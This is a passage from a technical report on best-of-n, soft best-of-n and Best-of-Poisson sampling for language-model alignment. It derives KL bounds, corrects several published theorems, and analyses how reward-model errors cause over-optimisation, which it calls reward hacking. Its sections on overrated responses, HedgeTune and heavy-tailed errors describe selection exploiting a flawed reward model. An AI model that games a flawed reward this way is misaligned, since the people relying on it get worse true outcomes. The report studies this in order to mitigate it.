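$$\pi_{n,\beta}(y)=n\,\pi_0(y)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w(y)}{w(y)+w(y_2)+\dots+w(y_n)}\right].$$

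The formula is exact even when the same response appears several times in the pool. The fraction is at most 1, so soft best-of-n, like best-of-n, can't multiply any probability by more than $n$.

Dividing by $\pi_\beta(y)=\pi_0(y)\,w(y)/Z$ gives

$$\frac{\pi_{n,\beta}(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{Z}{\overline W}\right],\qquad \overline W=\frac{w(y)+w(y_2)+\dots+w(y_n)}{n}.$$

$\overline W$ is the average weight in a pool that contains $y$. If it always equalled $Z$, soft best-of-n would be identical to the optimal policy. A response with a very large weight raises the average of any pool it is in, so soft best-of-n returns it less often than the optimal policy does.

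The upper bound takes two applications of Jensen's inequality. The average of $1/\overline W$ is at least 1 over the average of $\overline W$, and the average of $\overline W$ is $Z\big(1+(w(y)/Z-1)/n\big)$. Therefore

$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{n,\beta}(y)}\le\log\!\left(1+\frac{w(y)/Z-1}{n}\right).$$

Now average over $y$ under the tilted policy. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of $w(y)/Z$ under the tilted policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]/Z^2$. This equals $1+\mathrm{CV}^2$, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation divided by their mean under the base policy. The result is Theorem 1 of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*:

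$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta})\le\log\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right).$$

$\mathrm{CV}^2$ equals the chi-squared divergence of the tilted policy from the base, which also determines the effective sample size of a pool. If a pool of $N$ scored responses has effective sample size $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$, then $N/N_{\mathrm{eff}} - 1$ estimates $\mathrm{CV}^2$.

The KL gap is the divergence from the sampling method to the tilted policy, and the bound limits the divergence in the opposite direction. The two divergences are nearly equal when the distributions are close. In the three-response example with $n=4$, the gap is 0.100 nats, the divergence in the opposite direction is 0.122, and the bound is 0.370.

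For the KL gap itself, a theorem of Phan and colleagues helps. They prove that soft best-of-n is never further from the base policy than the tilted policy is:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{n,\beta}\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

By Lemma 2 of Yang and colleagues, the KL gap is then at most the shortfall in expected reward divided by $\beta$. Soft best-of-n also stays within the KL budget for every $n$, whereas the divergence of best-of-n keeps growing with $n$ until best-of-n returns only top-scoring responses.

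Phan and colleagues add an upper bound on the distance moved that a user can estimate from rewards alone. For each pool of $n$ draws, compute the earlier estimate $\widehat\Delta$ from its $n$ normalised weights, and average over many pools. In the three-response example with $n=4$, this average is 0.117 nats, and the true distance is 0.072. An older bound from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*,

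$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R/\beta}},$$

uses only the range $R$ of the rewards and gives about 1.1 nats. It ignores how often the base policy produces high rewards, which is why it is so much looser here.

### The smallest safe β

For a given $n$, a smaller $\beta$ makes the weights more uneven and the bound worse. We can therefore ask how small $\beta$ may be if the divergence is to stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. By Theorem 1 it is enough that

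$$\mathrm{CV}^2\le n\,(e^\varepsilon-1).$$

If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and nothing else is known about them, $\mathrm{CV}^2$ can be as large as $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))$. The worst case is a pass/fail reward for which the tilted policy succeeds exactly half the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses this limit to derive a simple rule:

$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{\log(1+4n\varepsilon)}.$$

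For rewards with a range of $R$ instead of 1, the right-hand side gains a factor of $R$. The table shows the rule for $\varepsilon=0.1$, next to the smallest $\beta$ that satisfies the condition on $\mathrm{CV}^2$ when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1.

| $n$ | Smallest safe $\beta$, any rewards in [0, 1] | Smallest safe $\beta$, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
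| 64 | 0.30 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

The general rule improves very slowly because it guards against a rare response with the maximum reward. A user with a pool of scored responses can do better by estimating $\mathrm{CV}^2$ and lowering $\beta$ until the condition fails, though the pool may have missed such a response.

The general rule can also be uninformative for small $n$. The rewards in the three-response example span 0.804, so with $n=4$ the rule allows $\beta\ge0.84$. At $\beta=0.84$ the tilted policy is only 0.04 nats from the base policy, so a single draw from the base policy, with no selection, would meet the tolerance of 0.1.

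### How fast the gap closes

Theorem 1 shows that the divergence falls at least as fast as $1/n$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also claims, incorrectly, that this rate is tight, meaning that no better rate is possible in general. The paper supports the claim with an example that has two possible responses, but a small case of the same kind disproves it.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the base policy and have weights 3 and 1. The tilted policy returns the better one with probability 0.75. Soft best-of-2 draws two copies of the better response with probability 0.25 and one of each response with probability 0.5, so it returns the better response with probability $0.25+0.5\times0.75=0.625$. The table continues the calculation, with $\mathrm{CV}^2=0.25$ in the bound.

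| $n$ | Probability of the better response | Error | KL from tilted to soft | Bound $\log(1+\mathrm{CV}^2/n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.056 | 0.0077 | 0.061 |
| 16 | 0.738 | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.016 |

The error in probability falls like $1/n$. KL divergence between two nearly equal distributions is proportional to the square of their difference, so the divergence falls like $1/n^2$. At $n=16$ the bound is already about 40 times too large.

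The same holds for any finite set of responses. Write $\overline W=Z(1+\delta)$ and expand $1/(1+\delta)$ as $1-\delta+\delta^2$. The average of $\delta$ is $(w(y)/Z-1)/n$, and the average of $\delta^2$ is about $\mathrm{CV}^2/n$, so

$$\frac{\pi_{n,\beta}(y)}{\pi_\beta(y)}\approx1+\frac1n\left(1+\mathrm{CV}^2-\frac{w(y)}{Z}\right).$$

Under the tilted policy the average of $w(y)/Z$ is $1+\mathrm{CV}^2$, so the corrections average to zero and contribute nothing to the KL divergence at order $1/n$. What remains is half their mean square:

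$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta})\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(w/Z)}{2n^2}.$$

This is about $0.09/n^2$ for the two responses above and $4.2/n^2$ for the three-response example. It becomes accurate only once $n$ is large enough for pools to contain the heavily weighted responses.

The published calculation is wrong because it drops the $\delta^2$ term as negligible, although that term is of the same order as the terms it keeps. As a result, for weights 3 and 1 and $n=4$, the published formulas give probabilities of 0.667 and 0.286, which add up to 0.952 instead of 1.

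A second, related theorem in the paper states a lower bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the two-response example, this distance is the error column, which falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The proof's conclusion is that soft best-of-n gives every response less probability than the tilted policy does, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities add up to one.

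The correct $1/n$ rate was already known in the importance sampling literature. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) restates a bound showing that, for any function with values between −1 and 1, the average under sampling-importance resampling differs from the average under the target by at most $12(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)/n$. The total variation distance is therefore at most $6(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)/n$. The paper also bounds the mean squared error of an estimate made from one pool by $4(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)/n$, which corresponds to a typical error of order $1/\sqrt n$. A single pool is thus a less accurate approximation to the tilted policy than the output distribution is, because the output distribution averages over all pools.

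The claimed $1/n$ rate does hold for expected reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that soft best-of-n loses at most a fraction $M/(M+n)$ of the tilted policy's expected reward, where $M+1=e^{1/\beta}/Z$. In the two-response example with $n=4$, this bound is 11% and the actual loss is 7.5%.

For someone who needs a very accurate sample, there are faster ways to use the draws. Skare and colleagues show that a simple adjustment to the selection probabilities speeds up convergence. Cardoso and colleagues study a version that repeats the selection: keep the chosen response, draw $n-1$ new ones to compete with it, select again, and so on. If no weight exceeds $\omega Z$, the total variation distance after $k$ rounds is at most

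$$\left(\frac{2\omega-1}{2\omega+n-2}\right)^k.$$

In the three-response example, $\omega=6.8$. Ten rounds with pools of 16 take 151 draws and bring the distance below 0.0004, compared with about 0.009 for one pool of 151. But the rounds have to run one after another, so the user waits longer.

### How many draws a given budget needs

All these rates describe what happens once $n$ is large enough, and for a strongly tilted policy that can take far more draws than anyone would make. Since soft best-of-n multiplies probabilities by at most $n$, the log ratio of $\pi_\beta$ to $\pi_{n,\beta}$ is at least the log ratio of $\pi_\beta$ to $\pi_0$ minus $\log n$. Averaging under the tilted policy gives

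$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta})\ge\Delta-\log n,$$

where $\Delta$ is the tilted policy's divergence from the base. Getting within $\varepsilon$ nats therefore takes at least $e^{\Delta-\varepsilon}$ draws. The argument applies to best-of-n as well.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about $e^\Delta$ draws are also enough in many settings. More exactly, if $\log(\pi_\beta(y)/\pi_0(y))$ typically fluctuates by $s$ under the tilted policy, $n$ must exceed $e^\Delta$ by a factor of order $e^{s}$ for accurate estimates, and estimates fail if $n$ is below $e^\Delta$ by a similar factor.

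Their argument for the failure also applies to soft best-of-n. Let $n=e^{\Delta-t}$. By Markov's inequality, a base-policy response has a probability ratio above $e^{\Delta-t/2}$ with probability at most $e^{-(\Delta-t/2)}$, so the chance that any of the $n$ draws exceeds this ratio is at most $e^{-t/2}$. If $t$ is large, almost every pool consists entirely of responses below that ratio. When the tilted policy seldom returns responses below that ratio, no way of selecting from the pool can imitate it.

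### Independent tokens

Long responses show how large these numbers become. Suppose that a response has $m$ independent tokens and its reward is the sum of their rewards. The weight of the response is then a product, and so are the averages of $w$ and $w^2$. If $\mathrm{CV}_1$ is the coefficient of variation for one token,

$$1+\mathrm{CV}^2=(1+\mathrm{CV}_1^2)^m.$$

Theorem 1 becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta})\le\log\!\left(1+\frac{(1+\mathrm{CV}_1^2)^m-1}{n}\right).$$

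In Theorem 4 of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the numerator $\mathrm{CV}_1^{2m}$ should be $(1+\mathrm{CV}_1^2)^m-1$. The last step of the proof equates the two, but they are equal only for $m=1$. For example, suppose there are ten tokens, each of which passes or fails with equal probability and has weight 3 if it passes and 1 if it fails, as in the two-response example. The correct numerator is $1.25^{10}-1=8.3$, while the paper's is about one millionth. With $n=1$, the published bound would put the base policy within a millionth of a nat of the tilted policy, but the true divergence is 1.3 nats.

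The paper's formula for the required sample size has the same error. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ it asks for

$$n\ge\frac1\varepsilon\left(\frac{e^{2/\beta}-1}{4}\right)^m,$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty on the summed reward and each token's reward lies between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is above 1.24, the expression in brackets is less than 1, and longer responses would need fewer draws. The paper's broader conclusion, that selecting whole responses takes exponentially many draws, is still right.

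The corrected bound is pessimistic for long responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this kind of example, a binomial distribution tilted towards more successes, to show how the number of draws needed differs when estimated from variance rather than KL. With 100 of the pass/fail tokens above, the tilted policy passes 75 on average and $\Delta=13.1$ nats. Making $n$ comparable to $1+\mathrm{CV}^2=1.25^{100}$ would take 5 billion draws, while making it comparable to $e^\Delta$ would take about 480,000.

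*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews variance-based guarantees, which ensure accuracy once $n$ is well above $1+\mathrm{CV}^2$. These guarantees are safe, but Chatterjee and Diaconis explain that they often require more samples than necessary because the variance depends heavily on extreme responses that the target rarely produces. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) therefore proposes an effective sample size based on KL, which is $N e^{-\widehat\Delta}$ in this report's notation. For the five equally likely responses with $\beta=0.5$, it is 2.6, compared with 1.9 for the usual measure.

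The figure of 480,000 is only a rough guide, because the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4.8 nats under the tilted policy, and one standard deviation changes the number of draws by a factor of about 120. With 64 draws, however, soft best-of-n is clearly far from the tilted policy. It passes 70 tokens or fewer at least 98.8% of the time, compared with about 15% for the tilted policy, and the divergence between them is at least 8.9 nats.

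Soft best-of-n can reproduce the spread in total reward that best-of-n loses on long responses, provided $n$ is far enough above $e^\Delta$. Here the number of passing tokens has a standard deviation of 4.3 under the tilted policy, whereas best-of-480,000 selects responses with about 73 passing tokens, varying by only one or two.

Rare outcomes need even more draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, to estimate an event's probability to within a small percentage, we must replace $\Delta$ with the divergence from the base policy to the target restricted to that event. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this result into a single necessary and sufficient condition. The tilted policy above passes at least 85 tokens about 1.1% of the time. The restricted policy has a divergence of 29.5 nats from the base, so estimating this probability by soft selection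 would take trillions of draws.

Token-by-token selection again avoids the exponential growth. Soft selection among 16 candidates for each pass/fail token has a divergence of 0.0004 nats per token, or 0.04 nats over 100 tokens, and uses 1,600 candidate tokens. Selecting among whole responses would take at least 460,000 responses to get that close.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n changes how the winner is chosen, while Best-of-Poisson, discussed earlier for uniform rewards, randomises the number of draws. It samples $K$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, draws $K+1$ responses, and returns the one with the highest reward. The extra draw ensures at least one response.

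Without ties, the quantile of each draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is at most $u$ if all $K+1$ quantiles are, which for a given $K$ has probability $u\cdot u^K$. Averaging over $K$ gives

$$P(\text{quantile}\le u)=u\sum_{k=0}^\infty e^{-\mu}\frac{\mu^k}{k!}u^k=u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)},$$

and differentiating gives the density

$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}.$$

For uniform rewards, this matches the exponential form of the tilted policy's density except for the factor $1+\mu u$, which varies slowly at high rewards, where most selected samples fall. For large $\mu$, the best match is close to $\beta=1/(\mu+1)$, or 1 over the average number of draws.

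*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports that, at equal expected reward, the KL gap between its method and the optimal policy is at most 0.007 nats. Evaluating the paper's formula gives a maximum nearer 0.0007, at about $\mu=3.5$.

Ordinary best-of-4 has a gap of 0.019 nats. Its density falls to zero at the bottom of the ranking, unlike the tilted policy's. Best-of-Poisson corrects this because it sometimes draws only one sample and returns it regardless of its score, which happens 3% of the time with $\mu=3.5$. It also allows any average number of draws, so a user can match a small KL budget between the KL values of best-of-1 and best-of-2.

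The near-equivalence depends on uniform rewards. The paper assumes them, arguing that this loses little generality because one can convert any continuous reward to its quantile. The conversion leaves the output of Best-of-Poisson unchanged, but it changes the tilted policy. For non-uniform rewards, Best-of-Poisson approximates the base policy tilted by the quantile $F$, which can be far from the policy tilted by the reward $r$.

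With normally distributed rewards and $\mu=15$, which means 16 draws on average, Best-of-Poisson is 1.78 nats from the base policy and has an expected reward of 1.75 standard deviations. The tilted policy at the same distance reaches 1.89. Best-of-Poisson's divergence from that tilted policy is 0.26 nats, only slightly less than the 0.29 for best-of-16. Soft best-of-n can get as close to the tilted policy as desired with enough draws. At the KL budget of best-of-16, its divergence from the tilted policy is at most 0.04 nats with 1,000 draws.

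### Choosing among hard, soft and Poisson selection

With only a few draws, all of the methods may miss the target, and which one is best depends on what the user wants. The next table uses the three-response example again, with four draws, or four on average for Best-of-Poisson. The target is still the tilted policy with $\beta\approx0.34$. The second soft policy selects among the draws with a smaller parameter, 0.16.

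| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected reward | KL from base | KL gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.185 | 0.239 | 0.425 | 0.24 |
| Best-of-Poisson, $\mu=3$ | 0.354 | 0.463 | 0.182 | 0.231 | 0.360 | 0.19 |
| Soft best-of-4, 0.34 | 0.625 | 0.230 | 0.144 | 0.166 | 0.072 | 0.10 |
| Soft best-of-4, 0.16 | 0.544 | 0.275 | 0.181 | 0.202 | 0.146 | 0.07 |
| Tilted policy | 0.466 | 0.193 | 0.340 | 0.318 | 0.425 | 0 |

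Best-of-4 has the highest expected reward of the four sampling methods because no rule can get more reward from the same pool of answers than picking the best one. Hard selection is therefore the right choice for a user who wants the most reward from a fixed number of draws and doesn't care which distribution the answers come from.

Soft selection is the better choice when the distribution itself matters and the sizes of the rewards are meaningful. It lacks the rank invariance of best-of-n, so $\beta$ has to suit the units of the reward model. It also has two parameters to set, $n$ and $\beta$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes this as a practical drawback and gives it as a reason for proposing Best-of-Poisson.

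The second soft policy in the table shows that the selection parameter shouldn't always equal the target's $\beta$. With few draws, soft best-of-n stays too close to the reference policy, and a smaller parameter corrects for this. In the two-response example with weights 3 and 1, soft best-of-2 returns the better response 62.5% of the time. Lowering its parameter to zero turns it into best-of-2, which matches the target of 75% exactly. As $n$ grows, the best selection parameter approaches the target's $\beta$.

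To choose the parameter in practice, a user can score one large pool of samples and repeatedly draw groups of $n$ from it. For each candidate value, the user averages over the groups both the expected reward within a group and the estimate $\widehat\Delta$ computed from the group's weights. The user then picks the value that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the average $\widehat\Delta$, using the target policy's $\beta$. By the theorem of Phan and colleagues, the average $\widehat\Delta$ is at least the true divergence from the base policy, so apart from sampling error the result never overstates the penalised objective.

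Best-of-Poisson suits a narrower case, where the user trusts only the ranking, wants the policy tilted by the quantile, and can make only a few draws. From about 16 draws on, best-of-n is within 0.002 nats of the same target and uses a fixed number of draws, whereas the number in Best-of-Poisson varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of $\sqrt\mu$.

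## Allowing for errors in the reward model

Closeness to the tilted policy is a sensible aim only if the reward is right. The tilted policy gets the most reward for its KL divergence, but that reward is a reward model's score, $r(y)$. The user wants what the score stands for, such as a careful expert's verdict, which we call the true reward, $h(y)$. Let $\pi_r$ and $\pi_h$ be the tilted policies for the two rewards at the same $\beta$. A policy $\pi$ falls short of the best attainable value of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_h)$, which doesn't depend on its distance from $\pi_r$. A method that reproduced $\pi_r$ perfectly would still fall short by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_h)$, and a method that misses $\pi_r$ may end up closer to $\pi_h$.

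Dandapanthula and colleagues bound this loss. With $\beta$ as defined here,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_h)\le\frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r),$$

where $\rho$ is any distribution that covers the base policy's responses. $C$ is the largest factor by which the tilted policy for $r$, for $h$ or for any blend of the two exceeds $\rho$'s probability of a response. If $\rho$ is the base policy, the variance measures the reward model's error on ordinary responses, which may be tiny. But $C$ can be as large as one over the base probability of the rarest response, so accuracy on ordinary responses guarantees little.

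### One overrated response

Suppose the true rewards of base-policy responses are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores all but one response correctly. That response has a probability of one in 10,000 under the base policy and a true reward of −3, but the reward model gives it a high score $R$. Without this response, best-of-16 and the tilted policy with $\beta=0.522$ would have the same KL divergence from the base policy, 1.84 nats. The table shows how the overrated response affects the tilted policy at this $\beta$.

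| Score $R$ | Probability of the overrated response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 19% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 61% | −1.09 |
| 8 | 98.6% | −2.93 |

Best-of-16 returns the overrated response 0.16% of the time in every row, because it can't multiply any probability by more than 16. Its expected true reward stays at 1.76.

A user who monitors the KL divergence would notice the last row, where it reaches 9 nats. Limiting the divergence to 1.84 nats reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. For $R=8$ the penalty must rise to $\beta=0.95$, and the tilted policy still returns the overrated response 21% of the time, with an expected true reward of 0.21. Raising a response's probability from $p$ to $q$ adds roughly $q\log(q/p)$ nats, which for fixed $q$ grows only logarithmically as the response gets rarer. Under a limit of 1.84 nats, a policy can return a one-in-10,000 response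 up to 26% of the time and a one-in-100-million response up to 12% of the time. Best-of-16 would return the latter at most 16 times in 100 million.

Best-of-n also fails, but only when $n$ is large. If $R$ is at least 6, the expected true reward is 2.45 at $n=100$, peaks at about 2.74 near $n=500$, and falls to 2.65 at $n=1{,}000$ and −0.48 at $n=10{,}000$. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when the score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

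Milder errors have no such effect. If the score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, the average true reward at a given score is a linear function of the score. Any increase in the average score then raises the average true reward by a fixed fraction of that increase, for both policies and at any strength. The tilted policy therefore keeps its advantage, and best-of-16 gets 92% of the tilted policy's gain at equal KL. Which policy is better depends on whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few very high scores.

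### How true reward changes with n

Let $m(u)$ be the average true reward of base-policy responses at score quantile $u$. Without ties, best-of-n has expected true reward

$$T(n)=\int_0^1 m(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, $T$ has at most one turning point. $T$ can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or fall from the first extra draw. The theorem covers any family of policies in which stronger optimisation shifts probability towards higher scores in a regular way, including Best-of-Poisson and the tilted policy.

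The theorem is too strong as stated. A counterexample is $m(u)=10u-18u^2+9.5u^3$, which is bounded and never negative. With this function, the expected true reward of best-of-n rises from 1.375 at $n=1$ to 1.467 at $n=2$, falls to 1.398 at $n=9$, then rises towards 1.5 for large $n$, so it changes direction twice. The proof relies on a result about a fixed function but applies it to a function that changes with $n$.

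A corrected version for best-of-n takes two lines. Integrating by parts and differentiating gives

$$T'(n)=\int_0^1 m'(u)\,\log\frac1u\;u^n\,du.$$

Substituting $u=e^{-x}$ turns this into a Laplace transform, which can't change sign more often than the function it transforms. So $T$ has no more turning points than $m$. If true quality rises with the score up to some quantile and then falls, as in the example of an overrated response, $T$ has at most one turning point.

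The paper also predicts the pattern from the slope of $m$ at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top determines what happens at large $n$, but the slope at the bottom doesn't determine whether quality improves as $n$ first increases from 1. For example, if quality rises over the lowest tenth of the ranking and falls at the same rate after that, best-of-n gets worse from the second draw on, although the rule predicts an initial improvement.

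In the paper's toy example, the score $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that the best response has reward 1. A random response has an average reward of 0.19. The average for best-of-n peaks at 0.68 for $n=12$ and $n=13$, then falls to 0.32 by $n=80$. The average for the policy tilted by the score peaks at about 0.66. Similar peaks are expected, because the two policies nearly coincide for uniform scores and so over-optimise in much the same way.

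### HedgeTune

The same paper proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the turning point from a set of responses with both scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to quantiles and then solves

$$\int_0^1 m(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0,$$

which is the condition $T'(n)=0$. For the tilted policy, the derivative of expected true reward with respect to $1/\beta$ is the covariance of $h$ and $r$ among the responses that the policy returns. Stronger optimisation therefore stops helping once higher-scoring responses are no longer better on average within that group. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune uses the covariance within a pool of $n$ draws, averaged over pools.

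The curve can turn more than once, and a turning point can be a minimum, so plotting $T(n)$ over a range of $n$ is safer than relying on a single root.

The first experiment uses 60,000 machine-written summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the reward model by reversing the relation between score and true reward among the top 5% to 20% of responses. They then measured the chance that the selected summary beats a random one by at least 10% in true reward. When only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\beta$ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from $n\approx50$ onward.

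In the second experiment, the reward models' errors arose from training. A large reward model, AlpacaRM, provided the true reward, and small reward models with 44 million parameters were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preference labels, with either no label noise or 25% of labels flipped. Each of 800 prompts had 12,600 scored responses. Over-optimisation was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was $n=1$. When the true reward rose to a peak first, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\beta$ reached that peak and then stayed almost level as $n$ grew.

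Soft best-of-n stays level because a larger pool only brings it closer to the tilted policy for that $\beta$. It is safe at large $n$ if that policy is safe, but not if a rare overrated response dominates the policy, as in the last rows of the table above.

### Regret bounds for hard and soft selection

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the regret, meaning the expected true reward of always returning a truly best response minus that of the method. It first converts both $h$ and $r$ to quantiles, so both are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. Let $e$ be the largest difference between them for any response, and let $p_r$ and $p_h$ be the base probabilities of the responses that $r$ and $h$ rank highest. For best-of-n the bound is

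$$\text{regret}\le e\left(\frac1{\sqrt{p_r}}+\frac1{\sqrt{p_h}}\right)+\sqrt{2\log\!\left(1+\frac{1/p_r-1}{n}\right)}.$$

The first term accounts for reward errors and the second for too few draws. The bound for soft best-of-n replaces $e$ with the smaller $\sqrt{\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{(h-r)^2/\beta}]}$, an average error that weights large errors more heavily. It also adds $\beta\log(1/p_h)$ to account for not always choosing the top response. Hard selection has the better bound when the reward model is good, but soft selection can have the better one when the reward model is poor.

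Regret can't exceed 1, so these bounds are informative only when they are below 1, which happens only under narrow conditions. If the top-ranked responses have a base probability of one in 10,000, the bound for best-of-n falls below 1 only with more than 15,000 draws, even if the reward model is perfect. The bound also requires every response's quantile to be correct to within half a percentile. Even when soft selection has a smaller upper bound, its actual regret may not be lower. The paper's lower bound doesn't settle which method has lower regret, because it gets weaker as the reward error grows.

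The paper's experiment is better evidence. A small language model, Olmo-2 1B, answered prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour, and another language model judged how harmless the answers were. More draws helped when a strong reward model, ArmoRM 8B, was used for selection. With a weaker one, Beaver 7B, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large $n$, and soft selection reduced the decline. The differences with Beaver were small, with all scores between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalised scale.

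### Judging by win rate

In March 2026 Sriraman and Block re-examined whether best-of-n is optimal when the reward model is wrong. They measure success by win rate against the base policy. They define the reward model's error, $\varepsilon$, as the fraction of pairs of base-policy responses that it orders differently from the true reward, with a half count when only one of the two has a tie. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

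$$n\,\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon+\sum_y\big(\pi^*(y)-M\pi_0(y)\big)_+,\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term grows with $n$ and comes from over-optimisation. Its proof uses the cap on best-of-n: if no probability rises more than $n$-fold, neither does the rate of wrongly ordered pairs. The second term is the probability that $\pi^*$ gives to responses beyond $M$ times their base probability, which best-of-n can't match with so few draws. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method that works from samples and scores can do better in general, apart from the logarithmic factor. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal for win rate, provided that the user chooses $n$ well.

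The tilted policy has no such guarantee. In the example above, about two pairs in 10,000 are in the wrong order, whatever the value of $R$. The first term for best-of-16 is then about 0.03, while at $R=8$ the tilted policy loses to the base policy almost every time. Tilting by the score's quantile instead of the score removes this weakness, because it multiplies probabilities by at most

$$\frac{1/\beta}{1-e^{-1/\beta}},$$

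which is close to $1/\beta$ for small $\beta$. This is another reason to train on quantiles if the reward model's highest scores are doubtful.

Sriraman and Block recount an earlier, less favourable analysis of best-of-n by Huang and colleagues (2025), who judged methods by expected true reward and assumed a small mean squared error in the scores. Under those assumptions best-of-n is suboptimal, and a more complicated method with a chi-squared penalty is better. In their experiments, however, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did at least as well. The disagreement is about whether to measure expected reward or win rate. Win rate counts a loss to the base policy the same whether the response is slightly worse or disastrous, so it suits a user who wants better answers on average, but not one whose main concern is a rare, very harmful response.

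Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as the number of draws increases. It draws $N$ responses and returns one of the $N/M$ highest-scoring at random. For large $N$ this is the base policy restricted to its top-scoring fraction $1/M$, so no probability rises by more than about a factor of $M$. The user still has to choose $M$, which involves the same trade-off as choosing $n$.

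### Heavy-tailed errors

The problem of overrated responses is most extreme when the score's errors have a heavy upper tail. In the result described earlier, Kwa and colleagues showed that no KL budget then limits the expected score and the true reward may hardly change, which they called catastrophic Goodhart. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy gained at least 10 points by returning extreme responses one time in 1,000. If those extreme scores are errors and the true reward is bounded, the true reward can change by at most 0.1% of its range.

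Best-of-n keeps every policy it produces within a limited distance of the base policy, but it can still lose its gains in true reward as $n$ grows. This happens if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of a bounded true reward, because an extremely high score then almost always means a large error. The average true reward of the selected responses falls back to the base policy's average. It falls below that average only if the extreme scores go to bad responses in particular, as in the overrated-response example.

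Zhang and colleagues trace the failure of the KL budget to how it measures distance. KL divergence averages the log ratio of probabilities, so a very large ratio on rarely returned responses costs little. They replace it with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\pi(y)^\alpha\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha},$$

which gives large ratios more weight. A budget in this divergence does limit the expected score for rewards with tails like $e^{-t^\theta}$. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability by a power of $r-t$ above a threshold $t$, and by zero below it. For $\alpha=2$ the factor is linear in the score, where the tilted policy's is exponential.

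The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ for best-of-n is at most $\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}$. For $n=16$, this bound rises from 1.84 nats near $\alpha=1$ to 2.11 at $\alpha=2$ and never exceeds $\log16\approx2.77$ for any $\alpha$. The tilted policy with the same KL divergence and $R=8$ has a log ratio of 7.6 on the overrated response. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in how much they raise the probability of a response with an extreme score.

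### Comparisons with trained and tilted policies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the best-known comparison of best-of-n and RL under reward error. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. For both methods, gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because most of the RL runs had no KL penalty.

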